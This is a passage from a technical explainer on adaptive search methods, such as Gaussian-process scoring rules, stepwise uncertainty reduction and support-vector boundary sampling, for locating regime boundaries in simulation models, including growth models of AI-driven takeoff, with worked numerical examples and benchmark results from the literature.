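|---|---|---|---|---|
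| 1 microsecond | under 1 millisecond | under 1 millisecond | 0.16 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 1 second | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 hour | 17 days | 4 days | 18 years | 4.6 years |

In the first row, time spent programming an adaptive search is wasted. The published takeoff models that reduce to a formula or a short recursion belong there, at least while they have only a few uncertain inputs. In the middle row, bisection cuts computing time from a weekend to a night. In the last row, bisection makes the two-parameter problem manageable, but the four-parameter problem remains out of reach at this spacing, so the modeller has to accept a coarser boundary, fix some parameters, or use a surrogate that exploits the smoothness of the output.

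A grid gains more than bisection from extra machines, because its runs can all take place at once, while each bisection step has to wait for the one before. If each run takes an hour, a two-parameter grid of 400 runs takes one hour on 400 machines and 20 hours on 20 machines. Bisecting 20 lines in parallel takes five hours in either case. Bai and colleagues note that their method works one run at a time, and leave a parallel version to future research.

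Adaptive runs are also harder to reuse. If each run on a grid has saved the dates of its doublings, a modeller who later asks about ten years of progress in one year, or 80 doublings, can relabel the old results without running the model again. Runs clustered around the three-year boundary give much less information about the ten-year one, so the search has to start again with a few good first guesses.

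## How does a surrogate model choose the next run?

In the worked example, a straight line through two runs gave a good first guess at the boundary. But a line gives no estimate of its own error, which an adaptive search needs to tell which parts of the boundary are still uncertain. Modellers most often use a Gaussian process as the surrogate for this. At every setting, it gives a predicted output, the mean μ, and a standard deviation σ that shows how far off the prediction could be.

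### Predicting from two runs

A Gaussian process rests on the assumption that nearby settings give similar outputs. The kernel is the formula that turns distance into similarity. Under a common kernel, the squared exponential, the outputs at two settings a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The prediction at an untried setting is then

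μ = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ² = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the outputs so far, minus an assumed average, and s is the standard deviation before any runs. K holds the covariances between the runs, and k the covariances between the new setting and each run. The mean is a weighted sum of past outputs. The formula for σ contains the positions of the runs but not their outputs.

The first two runs of the bisection had an initial speed-up of 4. In these runs, 24 doublings took 12.4 months at r = 1.2 and 7.0 months at r = 2.0. The output is ln(months/12), which is zero on the boundary, so the two runs give 0.04 and −0.54. With an assumed average of 0, s = 1 and ℓ = 0.8, the two runs have a correlation of 0.61 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.88 with the midpoint, r = 1.6. Each run therefore gets a weight of 0.88/(1 + 0.61) = 0.55, so at the midpoint μ is −0.28 and σ is 0.17. The prediction is 9.1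 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 to 12.8, and the true value is 8.5.

At r = 3.6, far from both runs, σ is 0.99, almost what it was before any runs. At r = 0.4 the 95 per cent interval ends at 64 months, but the true answer is about 300 years. The output climbs much more steeply at low r than a length-scale of 0.8 allows, and two runs aren't enough to show that. So σ is reliable only if the kernel suits the model. Modellers re-estimate ℓ and s as runs accumulate, and look for an output that changes evenly, such as the signed slope of the doubling times.

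### Filling in the loop

Each step of the adaptive loop leaves the modeller some choices.

In *Sequential design of computer experiments*, Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2012) describe how many initial runs to make as a largely open question. They give a rule of thumb of ten runs per parameter, though they used five per parameter in their two-parameter test. They also warn that the usual estimates of the kernel's constants are not guaranteed to be good once most runs sit in one narrow region, which is where an adaptive search puts them.

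Finding the setting with the highest score is itself a search problem, because the score has many peaks and they move after every run. Many modellers score a large random sample of settings and take the best. Franey, Ranjan and Chipman (2010), in *Branch and Bound Algorithms for Maximizing Expected Improvement Functions*, instead split the parameter space into boxes, work out the highest score each box could contain, and discard any box that can't beat a score already available elsewhere. They located contours with fewer runs this way than with a genetic algorithm, which searches by random variation and selection.

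When several machines are free, the modeller can choose a batch of runs. Since σ doesn't depend on the outputs, the modeller can pick one run, update σ as if it had finished, hold μ fixed, and pick the next. Betti and colleagues describe this as the standard approach.

### Three settings, and which to run next

Let θ be the threshold that defines the boundary, such as 12 months. Suppose the surrogate gives these predictions at three untried settings.

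| | Distance from threshold, \|μ − θ\| | Standard deviation, σ |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Setting 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Setting 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

**The straddle rule**, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2006, scores a setting by 1.96σ − |μ − θ|. When the 95 per cent interval around μ contains the threshold θ, the score is positive and equals the distance from θ to the nearer end of the interval. The three settings score −0.002, 0.284 and 0.088, so the next run uses setting 2.

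**The ratio rule** picks the setting with the smallest |μ − θ|/σ, because the surrogate is most likely to have put that setting on the wrong side of the threshold. The probability of this error is Φ(−|μ − θ|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratios at settings 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1.25 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 2, 11 and 42 per cent, so the next run goes to setting 3.

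A run at setting 3 would add little information, even though its label is the most doubtful. The output there is almost certainly within about 0.1 of the threshold, so the boundary must pass close by unless the output is nearly flat, and a run would only refine the boundary's position. At setting 2, the output could be anywhere from 0.3 on one side of the threshold to 1.3 on the other, so a run might reveal a stretch of boundary that the surrogate has badly misplaced. Statisticians call choosing a run like setting 3 exploitation and choosing one like setting 2 exploration.

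The multiplier, 1.96 here, sets how much weight uncertainty gets relative to closeness to the threshold. Setting 2 scores higher than setting 3 only when the multiplier is above 1.4. Setting 1 scores lower than setting 3 at any multiplier, because the two are equally uncertain and setting 3 is closer to the threshold.

*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025) generalises this by discarding every setting that another setting matches or beats on both uncertainty and closeness, which here leaves settings 2 and 3. The familiar scoring rules often amount to different ways of choosing from the remaining settings. In the paper's tests, the ranking of these rules changed from problem to problem, while rules that shifted the balance between uncertainty and closeness during the search met every accuracy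 target within the budget.

In *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020) point out another weakness of the ratio rule. Its score is the same everywhere on the estimated boundary, because the ratio is zero wherever μ = θ, whatever σ is. The rule therefore cannot distinguish a well-studied stretch of boundary from a barely studied one. In practice, modellers apply it to a finite list of candidate settings, so the choice depends partly on how close each candidate happens to fall to the estimated boundary.

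### Intervals that only shrink

The level-set algorithm, from Gotovos and colleagues in 2013, uses the same kind of interval as the straddle rule but intersects each new interval for a setting with all the previous ones for that setting. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the stored interval is −0.2 to 0.4. If the next refit gives −0.3 to 0.5, the stored interval stays at −0.2 to 0.4. The score is again the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval, which is 0.2 here and would be 0.3 under the straddle rule. Once the stored interval lies wholly on one side of the threshold, the algorithm labels the setting as above or below it. The search can stop when every setting has a label.

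*Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) notes that this algorithm has proven limits on the number of runs it needs. The proofs require intervals wider than 1.96σ, with a multiplier that grows as the search goes on. According to Lyu and colleagues, the recommended multiplier makes the search explore too much in practice, and Gotovos and colleagues used 3. With a multiplier of 3, setting 1 would still be unlabelled, since its interval reaches 0.05 past the threshold.

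Keeping old intervals is risky if the initial kernel was wrong. In the two-run example, the interval at r = 0.4 had an upper limit of 64 months. The algorithm would keep that limit permanently, even after later runs showed the true value to be 300 years.

### Expected improvement for contours

Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis (2008) adapted a criterion from optimisation. They draw a band around the threshold whose half-width is κσ, where κ is a constant such as 2. A run whose output y lands inside the band earns κ²σ² − (y − θ)², and a run that lands outside earns nothing. The score is the average earning over the surrogate's prediction for y. With t = |μ − θ|/σ, and φ for the normal density, it works out as

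σ² × {(κ² − 1 − t²)[Φ(t + κ) − Φ(t − κ)] + (κ − t)φ(t + κ) + (κ + t)φ(t − κ)}

Bect and colleagues give the closed form, correcting a mistake in the original derivation. The part in braces depends only on the ratio t and is largest when t is 0. The factor σ² in front raises the scores of uncertain settings. At κ = 2 the three settings score 0.003, 0.335 and 0.008, so setting 2 scores highest by a factor of more than 40. A version by Bichon and colleagues, also from 2008, uses distances instead of squared distances, so the factor in front is σ and the preference for uncertain settings is weaker.

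**Targeted mean squared error**, which Picheny and colleagues introduced in 2010, multiplies the variance σ² by a weight that is large where the prediction is close to the threshold. Lyu and colleagues use a simple form in which the weight is the normal density of the prediction at θ, so the score is σφ(t). The three settings score 0.003, 0.073 and 0.020, so setting 2 again has the highest score.

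### Looking one run ahead

All the scores so far judge a setting by the prediction at that setting alone. A run also changes the predictions around it, and a run in the middle of a poorly explored region improves more of them than a run at its edge. Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed for estimating the probability that an engineered system fails, takes this into account. Let m(z) be the probability that the surrogate mislabels setting z. The next run goes to the setting x that minimises

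J(x) = E[ ∫ m_new(z) dz, given a run at x ]

where m_new is the mislabelling probability after the refit. The output of the run is still unknown, so the program takes about a dozen plausible values from the surrogate's prediction, refits the surrogate with each, adds up m_new over the whole space, and averages the totals.

With 30,000 sample settings and 12 possible outputs, choosing each run takes about 11 billion predictions. Bect and colleagues keep only the 500 settings with the highest chance of a wrong label, which cuts the number to 3 million. Keeping as few as 10 settings made little difference to the final accuracy.

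They compared the rules on a standard problem in structural reliability, a system with two random inputs that fails in about 0.4 per cent of cases. They repeated each search 100 times, starting with 10 runs each time. The table gives the average number of further runs before the estimated failure probability settled within a given margin of the answer from all 30,000 sample settings.

| Rule | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
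|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise uncertainty reduction, as above | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Targeted mean squared error, integrated, narrow window | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Targeted mean squared error, integrated, wide window | 22 | 52 | 80 |
| Expected improvement for contours, κ = 2 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Ratio rule | 21 | 29 | 36 |

Fewer than 50 runs in total therefore replaced 30,000. The choice of rule mattered much less than searching adaptively, with one exception. With a wide window around the threshold, the targeted rule behaves much like a space-filling design, and in 17 per cent of repeats it was still not within 1 per cent after 200 runs. The ratio rule was slower than the others to reach a rough answer but caught up by the end.

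On random test functions with one to three parameters, a variant of stepwise uncertainty reduction consistently performed best. Rules that need less computation did somewhat worse, but every adaptive rule did much better than a space-filling design. The test favours the adaptive rules, though, because the researchers drew the functions from the same Gaussian process that served as the surrogate, so the surrogate's kernel was guaranteed to be right.

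### When runs are noisy

If repeated runs at one setting give different outputs, as in the random growth model of Li and colleagues, the only change needed in the formulas for μ and σ is to add the noise variance, τ², to the diagonal of K. The surrogate then no longer passes exactly through each output, and one run at a setting reduces the variance there from σ² to σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²) instead of to zero.

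In the worked example with random doubling times, the total near the boundary varied by 2.5 months between runs. If σ is also 2.5 months, one run reduces it to 1.8 months. Runs at neighbouring settings also reduce σ, so the 170 runs that one setting needed on its own can be spread along the boundary.

Noise can also change which setting is worth running. Lyu and colleagues test a local version of stepwise uncertainty reduction that scores a setting by how much a run there is expected to lower its own chance of a wrong label. Without noise, one run settles the label, so this score picks the same setting as the ratio rule. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the example with three settings, a run at setting 3 lowers the chance of a wrong label only from 42 to 39 per cent, because the output is so close to the threshold that one noisy run can't show which side it is on. A run at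 setting 2 removes nearly all of its 11 per cent chance of a wrong label, so the rule now picks setting 2. The score is zero on the estimated boundary, so the rule places runs on either side of it.

Lyu and colleagues benchmarked functions of one, two and six parameters, with budgets of 100, 150 and 1,000 runs. They combined four scoring rules with several surrogates and four kinds of noise, and repeated each combination 100 times. The rules were a straddle rule with an adjustable multiplier, targeted mean squared error, the local rule just described, and an integrated rule that, like stepwise uncertainty reduction, adds up the chance of a wrong label over the whole space. In most cases the noise had heavy tails, so extreme values were far more common than under a normal distribution.

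The table shows the average share of the space that falls on the wrong side of the estimated boundary, with the best scoring rule in each case. The first figure is for a standard Gaussian process, and the second is for one that assumes Student-t noise, which has heavy tails.

| Parameters | Runs | Noise a tenth of the output's range | Noise half the output's range | Noise that varies between settings |
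|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.7% / 0.8% | 3.2% / 3.2% | 15.7% / 12.5% |
| 2 | 150 | 1.8% / 1.7% | 4.8% / 4.0% | 10.4% / 9.0% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 3.8% / 3.8% | 5.3% / 4.0% | 11.7% / 8.3% |

The heavy-tailed version performs as well or nearly as well in easy cases and clearly better in hard ones, because a few extreme outputs distort it less. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for noisy simulators.

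No scoring rule was best in every case. The integrated rule came first in 1 of the 16 combinations of surrogate and noise with one parameter, 3 with two parameters and 11 with six. In a small space, runs packed along the estimated boundary soon cover it all, so the integrated rule's extra calculation helps little. In a large space, most of the boundary is still unexplored, and spreading the runs out locates more of it. The straddle rule placed nearly all its runs close to the estimated boundary. Targeted mean squared error and the local rule placed about 45 per cent of theirs on the edges of the parameter space, where σ is high because runs can lie on one side only.

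The same researchers also priced a financial option that its holder can exercise on several dates, a problem that reduces to finding the boundary between exercising and waiting. With 80 settings and three simulations at each, the adaptive designs gave an average payoff of about 1.43, against 1.21 for a Latin hypercube. The Latin hypercube needed five times as many simulations to match the adaptive designs' payoff.

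The Python package hetgpy includes all four rules, as well as the mislabelling probability behind the ratio rule, so a modeller doesn't have to program them. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for problems with many parameters. The method uses one score to find regions near the boundary and another to refine the boundary inside those regions. The paper reports better accuracy per run than earlier methods.

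### Several outputs at once

Sometimes a modeller only needs to find where two boundaries meet, and mapping both in full would waste most of the runs. In the worked example, the line r = 1 and the boundary for 24 doublings in a year cross at an initial speed-up of 6. To find that point, the modeller looks for a run in which doubling times stay constant and the 24 doublings take exactly 12 months.

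*Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (Prim, Quinlan and colleagues, 2026) presents a search for such points. The search fits one surrogate to each output and decides at each step whether to explore or exploit, rather than combining the two in one score.

1. Set a tolerance. For each past run, take the output that missed its target by the most. Find the run for which this worst miss is smallest, and multiply that miss by 0.9.
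2. Find the setting with the highest probability that every output falls within the tolerance.
3. If that probability is at least 0.2, run the model there.
4. Otherwise explore. List candidate settings in the gaps between past runs, drop any that another candidate matches or beats on uncertainty for every output, and pick one of the rest at random.

Suppose three runs missed their two targets by (0.30, 0.10), (0.05, 0.40) and (0.20, 0.25). Their worst misses are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, and the tolerance is 0.9 times the smallest of these, or 0.225. No past run is within the tolerance, which keeps the search from repeating a setting. The tolerance shrinks each time a run has a smaller worst miss than any run before it.

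In tests with two parameters and two outputs, each search started with 5 runs and could use up to 25 in total. With three parameters and three outputs, it started with 10 and could use up to 40. On the first test, the method's median result over 50 repeats was better after 5 adaptive runs than that of any of its six competitors after 20. Two competitors were good single-boundary rules that alternated between the outputs, and they used runs on parts of the boundaries far from the crossing.

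The practical application was a high-speed vehicle with movable fins. The search looked for the position of the two side fins at which the forces that tilt the vehicle up or down and the forces that roll it are both zero. It consistently found this position in fewer than 15 runs, while space-filling designs made almost no progress.

If the boundaries never meet, the search ends up exploring at every step. Prim and colleagues suggest stopping after about ten exploratory runs in a row, which is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that no crossing exists. If there are several crossings, the search may find only one. All the tests had three parameters or fewer.

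### Searching for a change in stability

*Active search for Bifurcations* (Psarellis, Sapsis and Kevrekidis, 2024) uses the model's equations of motion instead of the outcomes of runs, which every method so far has used. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind. Many bifurcations happen where a steady state, a point at which nothing changes, gains or loses stability. For one variable with dx/dt = f(x), a small push away from the steady state dies out if f′ is negative there and grows if it is positive. With several variables, the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives play the same role. The boundary lies where an eigenvalue, or its real part if the system oscillates, crosses zero.

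The search fits a Gaussian process to a few observations of the rate of change f at different states and parameter values. It then solves the surrogate for its steady states and estimates the eigenvalue at each one, along with its uncertainty. The next observation goes where the squared eigenvalue could plausibly be smallest. Each observation needs only the rate of change at one state, so the search avoids long simulations and the labeling errors that a finite time horizon can cause.

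One test is a model of an insect population in a forest:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/15) − x²/(1 + x²)

In this population model, the first term is growth that levels off, and the second is losses to predators. For moderate values of the growth parameter a, the population can settle at either a low or a high level. Once a passes about 0.54, the low level disappears and the population jumps to an outbreak. Starting from five observations, the search converged quickly on a tipping point.

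The search found the bifurcation in all the other tests, which cover an oscillating chemical reaction, a chemical reactor, a four-variable model of epileptic seizures, and a reaction–diffusion system that the researchers reduced from 402 equations to four variables. The evidence on efficiency is weaker because the comparisons are with versions of the same search that estimate uncertainty by random sampling, not with a space-filling design or any of the scoring rules above.

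Growth models don't fit this method as they stand, because A never settles. Some do after a change of variables. Take Jones's equation with AI doing all the research, and let computing power grow at a steady rate n. The growth rate g of software then follows

dg/dt = g[λn − (β − λ)g]

If β is above λ, g settles at λn/(β − λ). With λ = 0.6 and n = 0.3 a year, that is 0.45 a year at β = 1, 1.8 at β = 0.7, and 18 at β = 0.61. The eigenvalue is −λn, or −0.18, in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the approaching boundary. The steady state stays stable as β falls toward λ, but its value grows without bound.

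The remedy is the one that helped with blow-up times. Use x = ln A as the clock and follow u = 1/g, so that infinite growth becomes u = 0:

du/dx = (β − λ)u − λnu²

The state u = 0, which represents infinite growth, is a steady state for every parameter value, and its eigenvalue is β − λ = −ε. When β is above λ, the eigenvalue is positive, so infinite growth is unstable and the model moves to steady growth. When β is below λ, infinite growth is stable and attracts every run. The eigenvalue crosses zero exactly at r = 1. Psarellis and colleagues derive formulas for two other types of crossing, so a modeller would have to adapt them.

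The method therefore needs a steady state that stays finite in some set of variables, equations that don't change with time, and a program that can start from any state the search selects. If software has a ceiling, stability no longer indicates the regime, because every run ends at the ceiling, whether in months or centuries, and the eigenvalue there doesn't change sign at the boundary between fast and slow runs. Finding that boundary requires full runs and one of the scoring rules above.

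## What if the output jumps or is missing at the boundary?

The scoring rules in the last section work from a predicted number, so they need an output that changes smoothly from one regime to the other. Some outputs jump instead. In the equation dA/dt = A²(b − t), the earlier test case for labelling programs, A falls back toward zero if b is below √2 and reaches infinity otherwise. If a modeller records the final value of A, the result is always zero or infinity, so the level set at 5, for example, is empty even though there is a regime boundary at b = √2.

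Betti and colleagues therefore define the boundary as the edge of the set of settings where the output is at or above the threshold. For a continuous output, this edge is the level set, where the output equals the threshold, but an output that jumps can have an edge without a level set. In one of their test cases, a ball rolls over ground with two dips, centred at 1 metre and 2 metres. Friction stops it in one dip or the other, so it doesn't come to rest at the 1.5-metre threshold, on the ridge between them.

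### How a smooth surrogate goes wrong

Suppose an output is −1 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other, and runs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give −1, −1, 1 and 1. The Gaussian process from the last section, fitted to these runs with s = 1, ℓ = 1 and an assumed average of 0, predicts 0 at x = 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true output there is −1 or 1, ten standard deviations from the prediction. The fit also overshoots at x = 0.5, where its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.58 to −1.10 and excludes the true value of −1.

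A shorter length-scale makes the intervals wide enough, but it widens them everywhere. With ℓ = 0.3, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 is 0.94, so the search keeps returning to a stretch where the output is constant. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which one length-scale has to smooth the output inside each region and also follow the jump, so the predicted surface ends up blurred near the boundary.

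A continuous output can also mislead the search. In the power-law model, the reciprocal blow-up time, 1/T*, is zero at every fading setting, so its level set at zero is the entire fading regime. Once the surrogate predicts values near zero there, the straddle score is about 1.96σ because the predicted distance from the threshold is almost zero, and the search spreads its runs over the whole regime.

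Some surrogates allow for jumps. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025) models outputs that are smooth except along a surface where they switch between two levels. It describes the original jump Gaussian process, from 2022, as predicting well but complex. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018), which models the electrical activity of the heart, first trains a classifier to locate the boundary and then a regression to predict the output inside it, with adaptive sampling at both stages.

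### Runs that return nothing

A run may also crash or return "not a number". In *Failure analysis of parameter-induced simulation crashes in climate models*, Lucas, Klein and colleagues (2013) varied 18 parameters of a climate model's ocean component across 540 runs, of which 46 crashed. They trained a group of classifiers on 360 of the runs and tested it on the other 180. In more than 96 per cent of pairs of one crashed and one completed test run, the group gave the crashed run the higher failure probability.

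The crashes were numerical. Many came at high values of two viscosity parameters, probably because these broke a stability limit that depends on the ocean model's one-hour time step. A shorter step would move that part of the crash boundary, so it is an artifact of the solver. A growth model run can also overflow when the model has no singularity. Before treating missing output as a regime, a modeller should rerun a few of the crashed settings with finer time steps, or with log A instead of time as the independent variable.

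An ordinary surrogate can't use runs whose outputs are still missing. *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues, 2025) compares three remedies for engineering design problems. In some of these problems, more than half the runs have missing outputs.

The simplest way to handle failed runs is to drop them, but the surrogate then has no record of them, and the search may propose the same failing setting repeatedly. The modeller can instead fill in a value for each failed run, but the estimated boundary then depends on the value chosen. Suppose the threshold is 3, a run at x = 0.4 gives 2, and a run at x = 0.6 fails. A straight line between the two points crosses the threshold at x = 0.5 if the modeller fills in 4, at 0.425 with 10, and at 0.402 with 100. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (2019), which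 concerns robots that learn by trial and error, also calls choosing a penalty for failed trials "problem-dependent and non-trivial".

The third remedy is to predict where runs fail, and it worked best in tests by Bussemaker and colleagues. A separate Gaussian process estimates the probability that a run will succeed, and the search considers only settings where that probability is high enough. They used this method to solve a jet-engine design problem that no earlier search of this type had solved, and in which half of all runs fail.

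### When one side of the boundary costs more

In *Optimization Under Constraints by Applying an Asymmetric Entropy Measure*, Lindberg and Lee look for the best setting when it lies on the edge of a region where the simulator returns no value. One Gaussian process predicts the output from the successful runs, and a second predicts p, the probability that a run returns a value.

The usual score for a doubtful label is the Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. Half the runs at that peak would fail and return nothing except a label. Lindberg and Lee use a lopsided entropy instead:

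S = 2p(1 − p) / (p − 2wp + w²)

This score peaks at p = w, which they set to 2/3 so that the search stays slightly inside the working region. They raise S to the fifth power to sharpen the peak, then multiply it by the expected improvement, the amount by which the run is expected to beat the best result so far. In the table, each score is scaled to a maximum of 1.

| p | Shannon entropy | Lopsided entropy | Fifth power |
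|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

In a test with four parameters, the search without the fifth-power sharpening proposed 50 settings, and none returned a value. With the sharpening, the search reached 0.2523, and the true minimum was 0.25.

Their practical case was a polluted site in Montana, where six wells pump groundwater to keep two plumes of solvent from reaching the Yellowstone River. After 365 runs, the search found pumping rates that cost $25,612. The best earlier optimiser got down to $23,714 but took 993 runs, and no earlier optimiser that finished within 500 runs had done better than $27,137.

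A search for the best point needs only one stretch of the boundary. To map the whole boundary, a modeller would drop the expected improvement and use entropy alone, but Lindberg and Lee note that entropy tends to pick settings in areas already explored. The lopsided score is useful only when runs on one side of the boundary are wasted. An explosive run of a growth model is not wasted if the program has saved the dates of its doublings.

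### Learning only the labels

A classifier learns from the settings and their labels, so it works the same way whether the output behind a label is 5, infinite or missing. For small numbers of runs, a common choice is the support vector machine. It gives every setting x a score, the decision function:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + f₀

The sum is over past runs. The label yᵢ is 1 for an explosive run and −1 for a fading one, K is a similarity function of the kind used in a Gaussian process, and aᵢ is a weight. The sign of f predicts the regime, and the settings where f = 0 form the estimated boundary.

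Training finds weights that make f at least 1 at every explosive run and at most −1 at every fading run. Of the functions that meet these conditions, it selects the flattest, which keeps the zero line as far as possible from the runs on both sides. An adjustable penalty on violations allows a few of them. Most weights are zero, and the runs with positive weights, called support vectors, lie mainly near the boundary.

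Take the two runs that opened the Gaussian process example, with r = 1.2 labelled slow and r = 2.0 labelled fast. With the same length-scale of 0.8, the similarity between them is 0.61. Both weights are then 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.5, and f₀ is zero:

f(r) = 2.5 × [K(2.0, r) − K(1.2, r)]

This is 1 at r = 2.0, about 0.55 at r = 1.8 and zero at r = 1.6, halfway between the runs. The straight line through the two outputs came much closer to the true boundary, so throwing away a smooth output makes the estimate less accurate. With one parameter, running the model wherever f = 0 is roughly bisection.

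### Why the most doubtful settings cluster

**Margin sampling** runs the candidate with the smallest |f|. A similar rule converts f into a probability and runs the candidate with the highest entropy. Both rules concentrate runs in a few places.

One reason is that, as with the ratio rule, every point on the estimated boundary gets the same score, however far away the nearest run is. Batches make this worse, because the ten candidates with the smallest |f| are often close together.

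The other reason is that f does not measure how much is unknown. Far from every run, all the similarities fall to zero and f settles at f₀. If f₀ is −0.8, the classifier labels the whole unexplored area as fading, and margin sampling avoids it because |f| isn't small there. A Gaussian process handles this better because its standard deviation rises with distance from past runs.

Standard accuracy checks don't reveal parts of the boundary that the search has missed. In *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014) considered using cross-validation, which hides some runs and tests whether the classifier labels them correctly, to decide when to stop their search. They rejected it because the labelled runs cluster around the parts of the boundary already found, so the classifier can score perfectly even when the search has missed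 other parts.

The paper's own remedy is to require a minimum spacing between runs. Each candidate starts at a random point and moves toward f = 0, and the program discards it if it ends up too close to an earlier run. The method also requires that nearby runs include both labels.

On a model of a genetic switch with four uncertain parameters, this search mislabelled less than 1 per cent of the space after an average of 127 runs. An earlier method that walks along the boundary in small steps needed 31,379 runs, and one that keeps subdividing a grid needed 91,250. Gorodetsky and Marzouk explain that the boundary in this model is almost flat, so a support vector machine needs very few points to describe it. On four two-parameter test shapes, the error also fell below 1 per cent, but more complicated boundaries needed more runs. One of them had two separate pieces, and the search found both.

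Other remedies cluster the low-|f| candidates and run the centre of each cluster, or penalise similarity to past runs. All of them still choose from a fixed list of candidates, which covers the parameter space more sparsely as the number of parameters grows.

### Sliding along the estimated boundary

Betti and colleagues generate candidates on the boundary itself. They turn the decision function into a landscape with height

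U(x) = ½ω f(x)²

The height is zero along the estimated boundary and rises on both sides. The constant ω sets how steeply it rises. They used ω = 50 throughout and found that values from 10 to 100 worked about equally well.

Candidates come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that simulates a ball rolling without friction:

1. Start a point near the estimated boundary and push it in a random direction.
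2. Follow its path for ten short time steps. The slope pushes the point back toward the valley floor but not along it, so the sideways part of the push carries it along the boundary.
3. Accept the new position with probability min(1, e^(H − H′)), where H and H′ are the total energy before and after. An exact path would conserve energy, so this step corrects for the finite time steps.
4. Push again from wherever the point now is.

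Most points end up where |f| is below 1/√50, or about 0.14. Ten simulated balls yield 2,000 candidates, and a greedy rule picks a batch of 5 or 10 that are far from each other and from past runs. The program then runs the model at those settings, retrains the classifier and starts again. In a timing test with up to ten parameters, generating candidates for a 200-run search took about a minute, which is negligible if each run takes tens of seconds.

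Momentum is important because a method that takes small random steps covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, while a rolling ball covers a distance proportional to the time it rolls. MALA, one of the rival methods in the tests, uses the same landscape and spreading rule but has no momentum.

Betti and colleagues evaluate the results with the F1 score and the Hausdorff distance. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts explosive settings labelled correctly, FP counts fading settings labelled explosive, and FN counts explosive settings labelled fading. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either the true or estimated boundary to the nearest point on the other. They divide it by the diagonal of the parameter space.

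The F1 score and the Hausdorff distance can give very different results for the same search. For example, in a square with sides of length 2 that is half explosive, a search might miss a spike of explosive settings 0.1 wide and 0.4 long. The F1 score would still be 0.99, but the Hausdorff distance would be 14 per cent of the square's diagonal.

Most tests average 200 repeats from different starting runs. The dam-break test averages 50.

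| Test | Parameters | Runs, first to last | How the sliding method did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle wave | 2 | 10 to 100 | Slightly ahead on Hausdorff distance, level on F1 |
| Steeper wave | 2 | 10 to 150 | Ahead on both measures |
| Tightly curved wave | 2 | 10 to 150 | Behind random sampling early, then best on Hausdorff distance |
| Rolling ball | 3 | 20 to 250 | About level with the other spread-out classifiers |
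| Genetic switch | 4 | 30 to 250 | Ahead, and the only method to reach an F1 of 0.99 in a notable share of repeats |
| Dam break | 4 | 30 to 200 | Ahead |

On the steeper wave, margin sampling and clustering did worse than random sampling on Hausdorff distance because they missed whole stretches of the boundary. On the tightly curved wave, random sampling did best at first. Ten starting runs are too few to show a boundary with that many bends, so it is too early to move along the first estimate. Betti and colleagues suggest using more starting runs if the modeller expects such a shape.

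Another test used a curved surface in two to six parameters. With two or three parameters, the sliding method, MALA and margin sampling with a spreading rule performed about equally well. From four parameters on, margin sampling with spreading became unreliable and MALA fell behind. The number of candidates stayed at 2,000, and Betti and colleagues concede that more candidates would help margin sampling but use more memory and time.

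Gaussian processes did badly on the three simulations. With the straddle rule, regression was competitive on the rolling ball in the first few batches but never reached an F1 of 0.97. On the genetic switch it failed to reach 0.95 in any repeat. Regression also struggled on the dam break, where the output, how long fast, shallow flow persists behind a hill, changes steeply at the boundary. All of these were ordinary Gaussian processes, so the comparison doesn't show how one built for jumps would have done. Betti and colleagues also say that regression would have been more efficient for the wave tests, because those outputs are smooth.

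The method's main limitation is that it only refines boundaries the starting runs have already found. If explosive settings form a separate region that no starting run has hit, f has no zero there and the search does not reach it. Thirty random starting runs have about a one-in-five chance of missing a region that fills 5 per cent of the space. The method also assumes that repeated runs at one setting give the same output.

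### Labels against numbers in a growth model

*Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (Lamperti, Roventini and Sani, 2017) applies adaptive sampling directly to a growth model. The "Island" model simulates 50 firms on a grid, where each island is a technology. Firms mine their current island, search for new ones, or copy more productive neighbours. The economy keeps growing only at some parameter settings.

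The surrogate is a large set of decision trees, which can follow jumps because each branch splits the settings at a cut-off. In each round, the program runs the model at settings chosen at random from those the trees predict to be positive. If there are none, it picks the settings with the most uncertain labels. This rule fills in the region of interest rather than tracing its edge.

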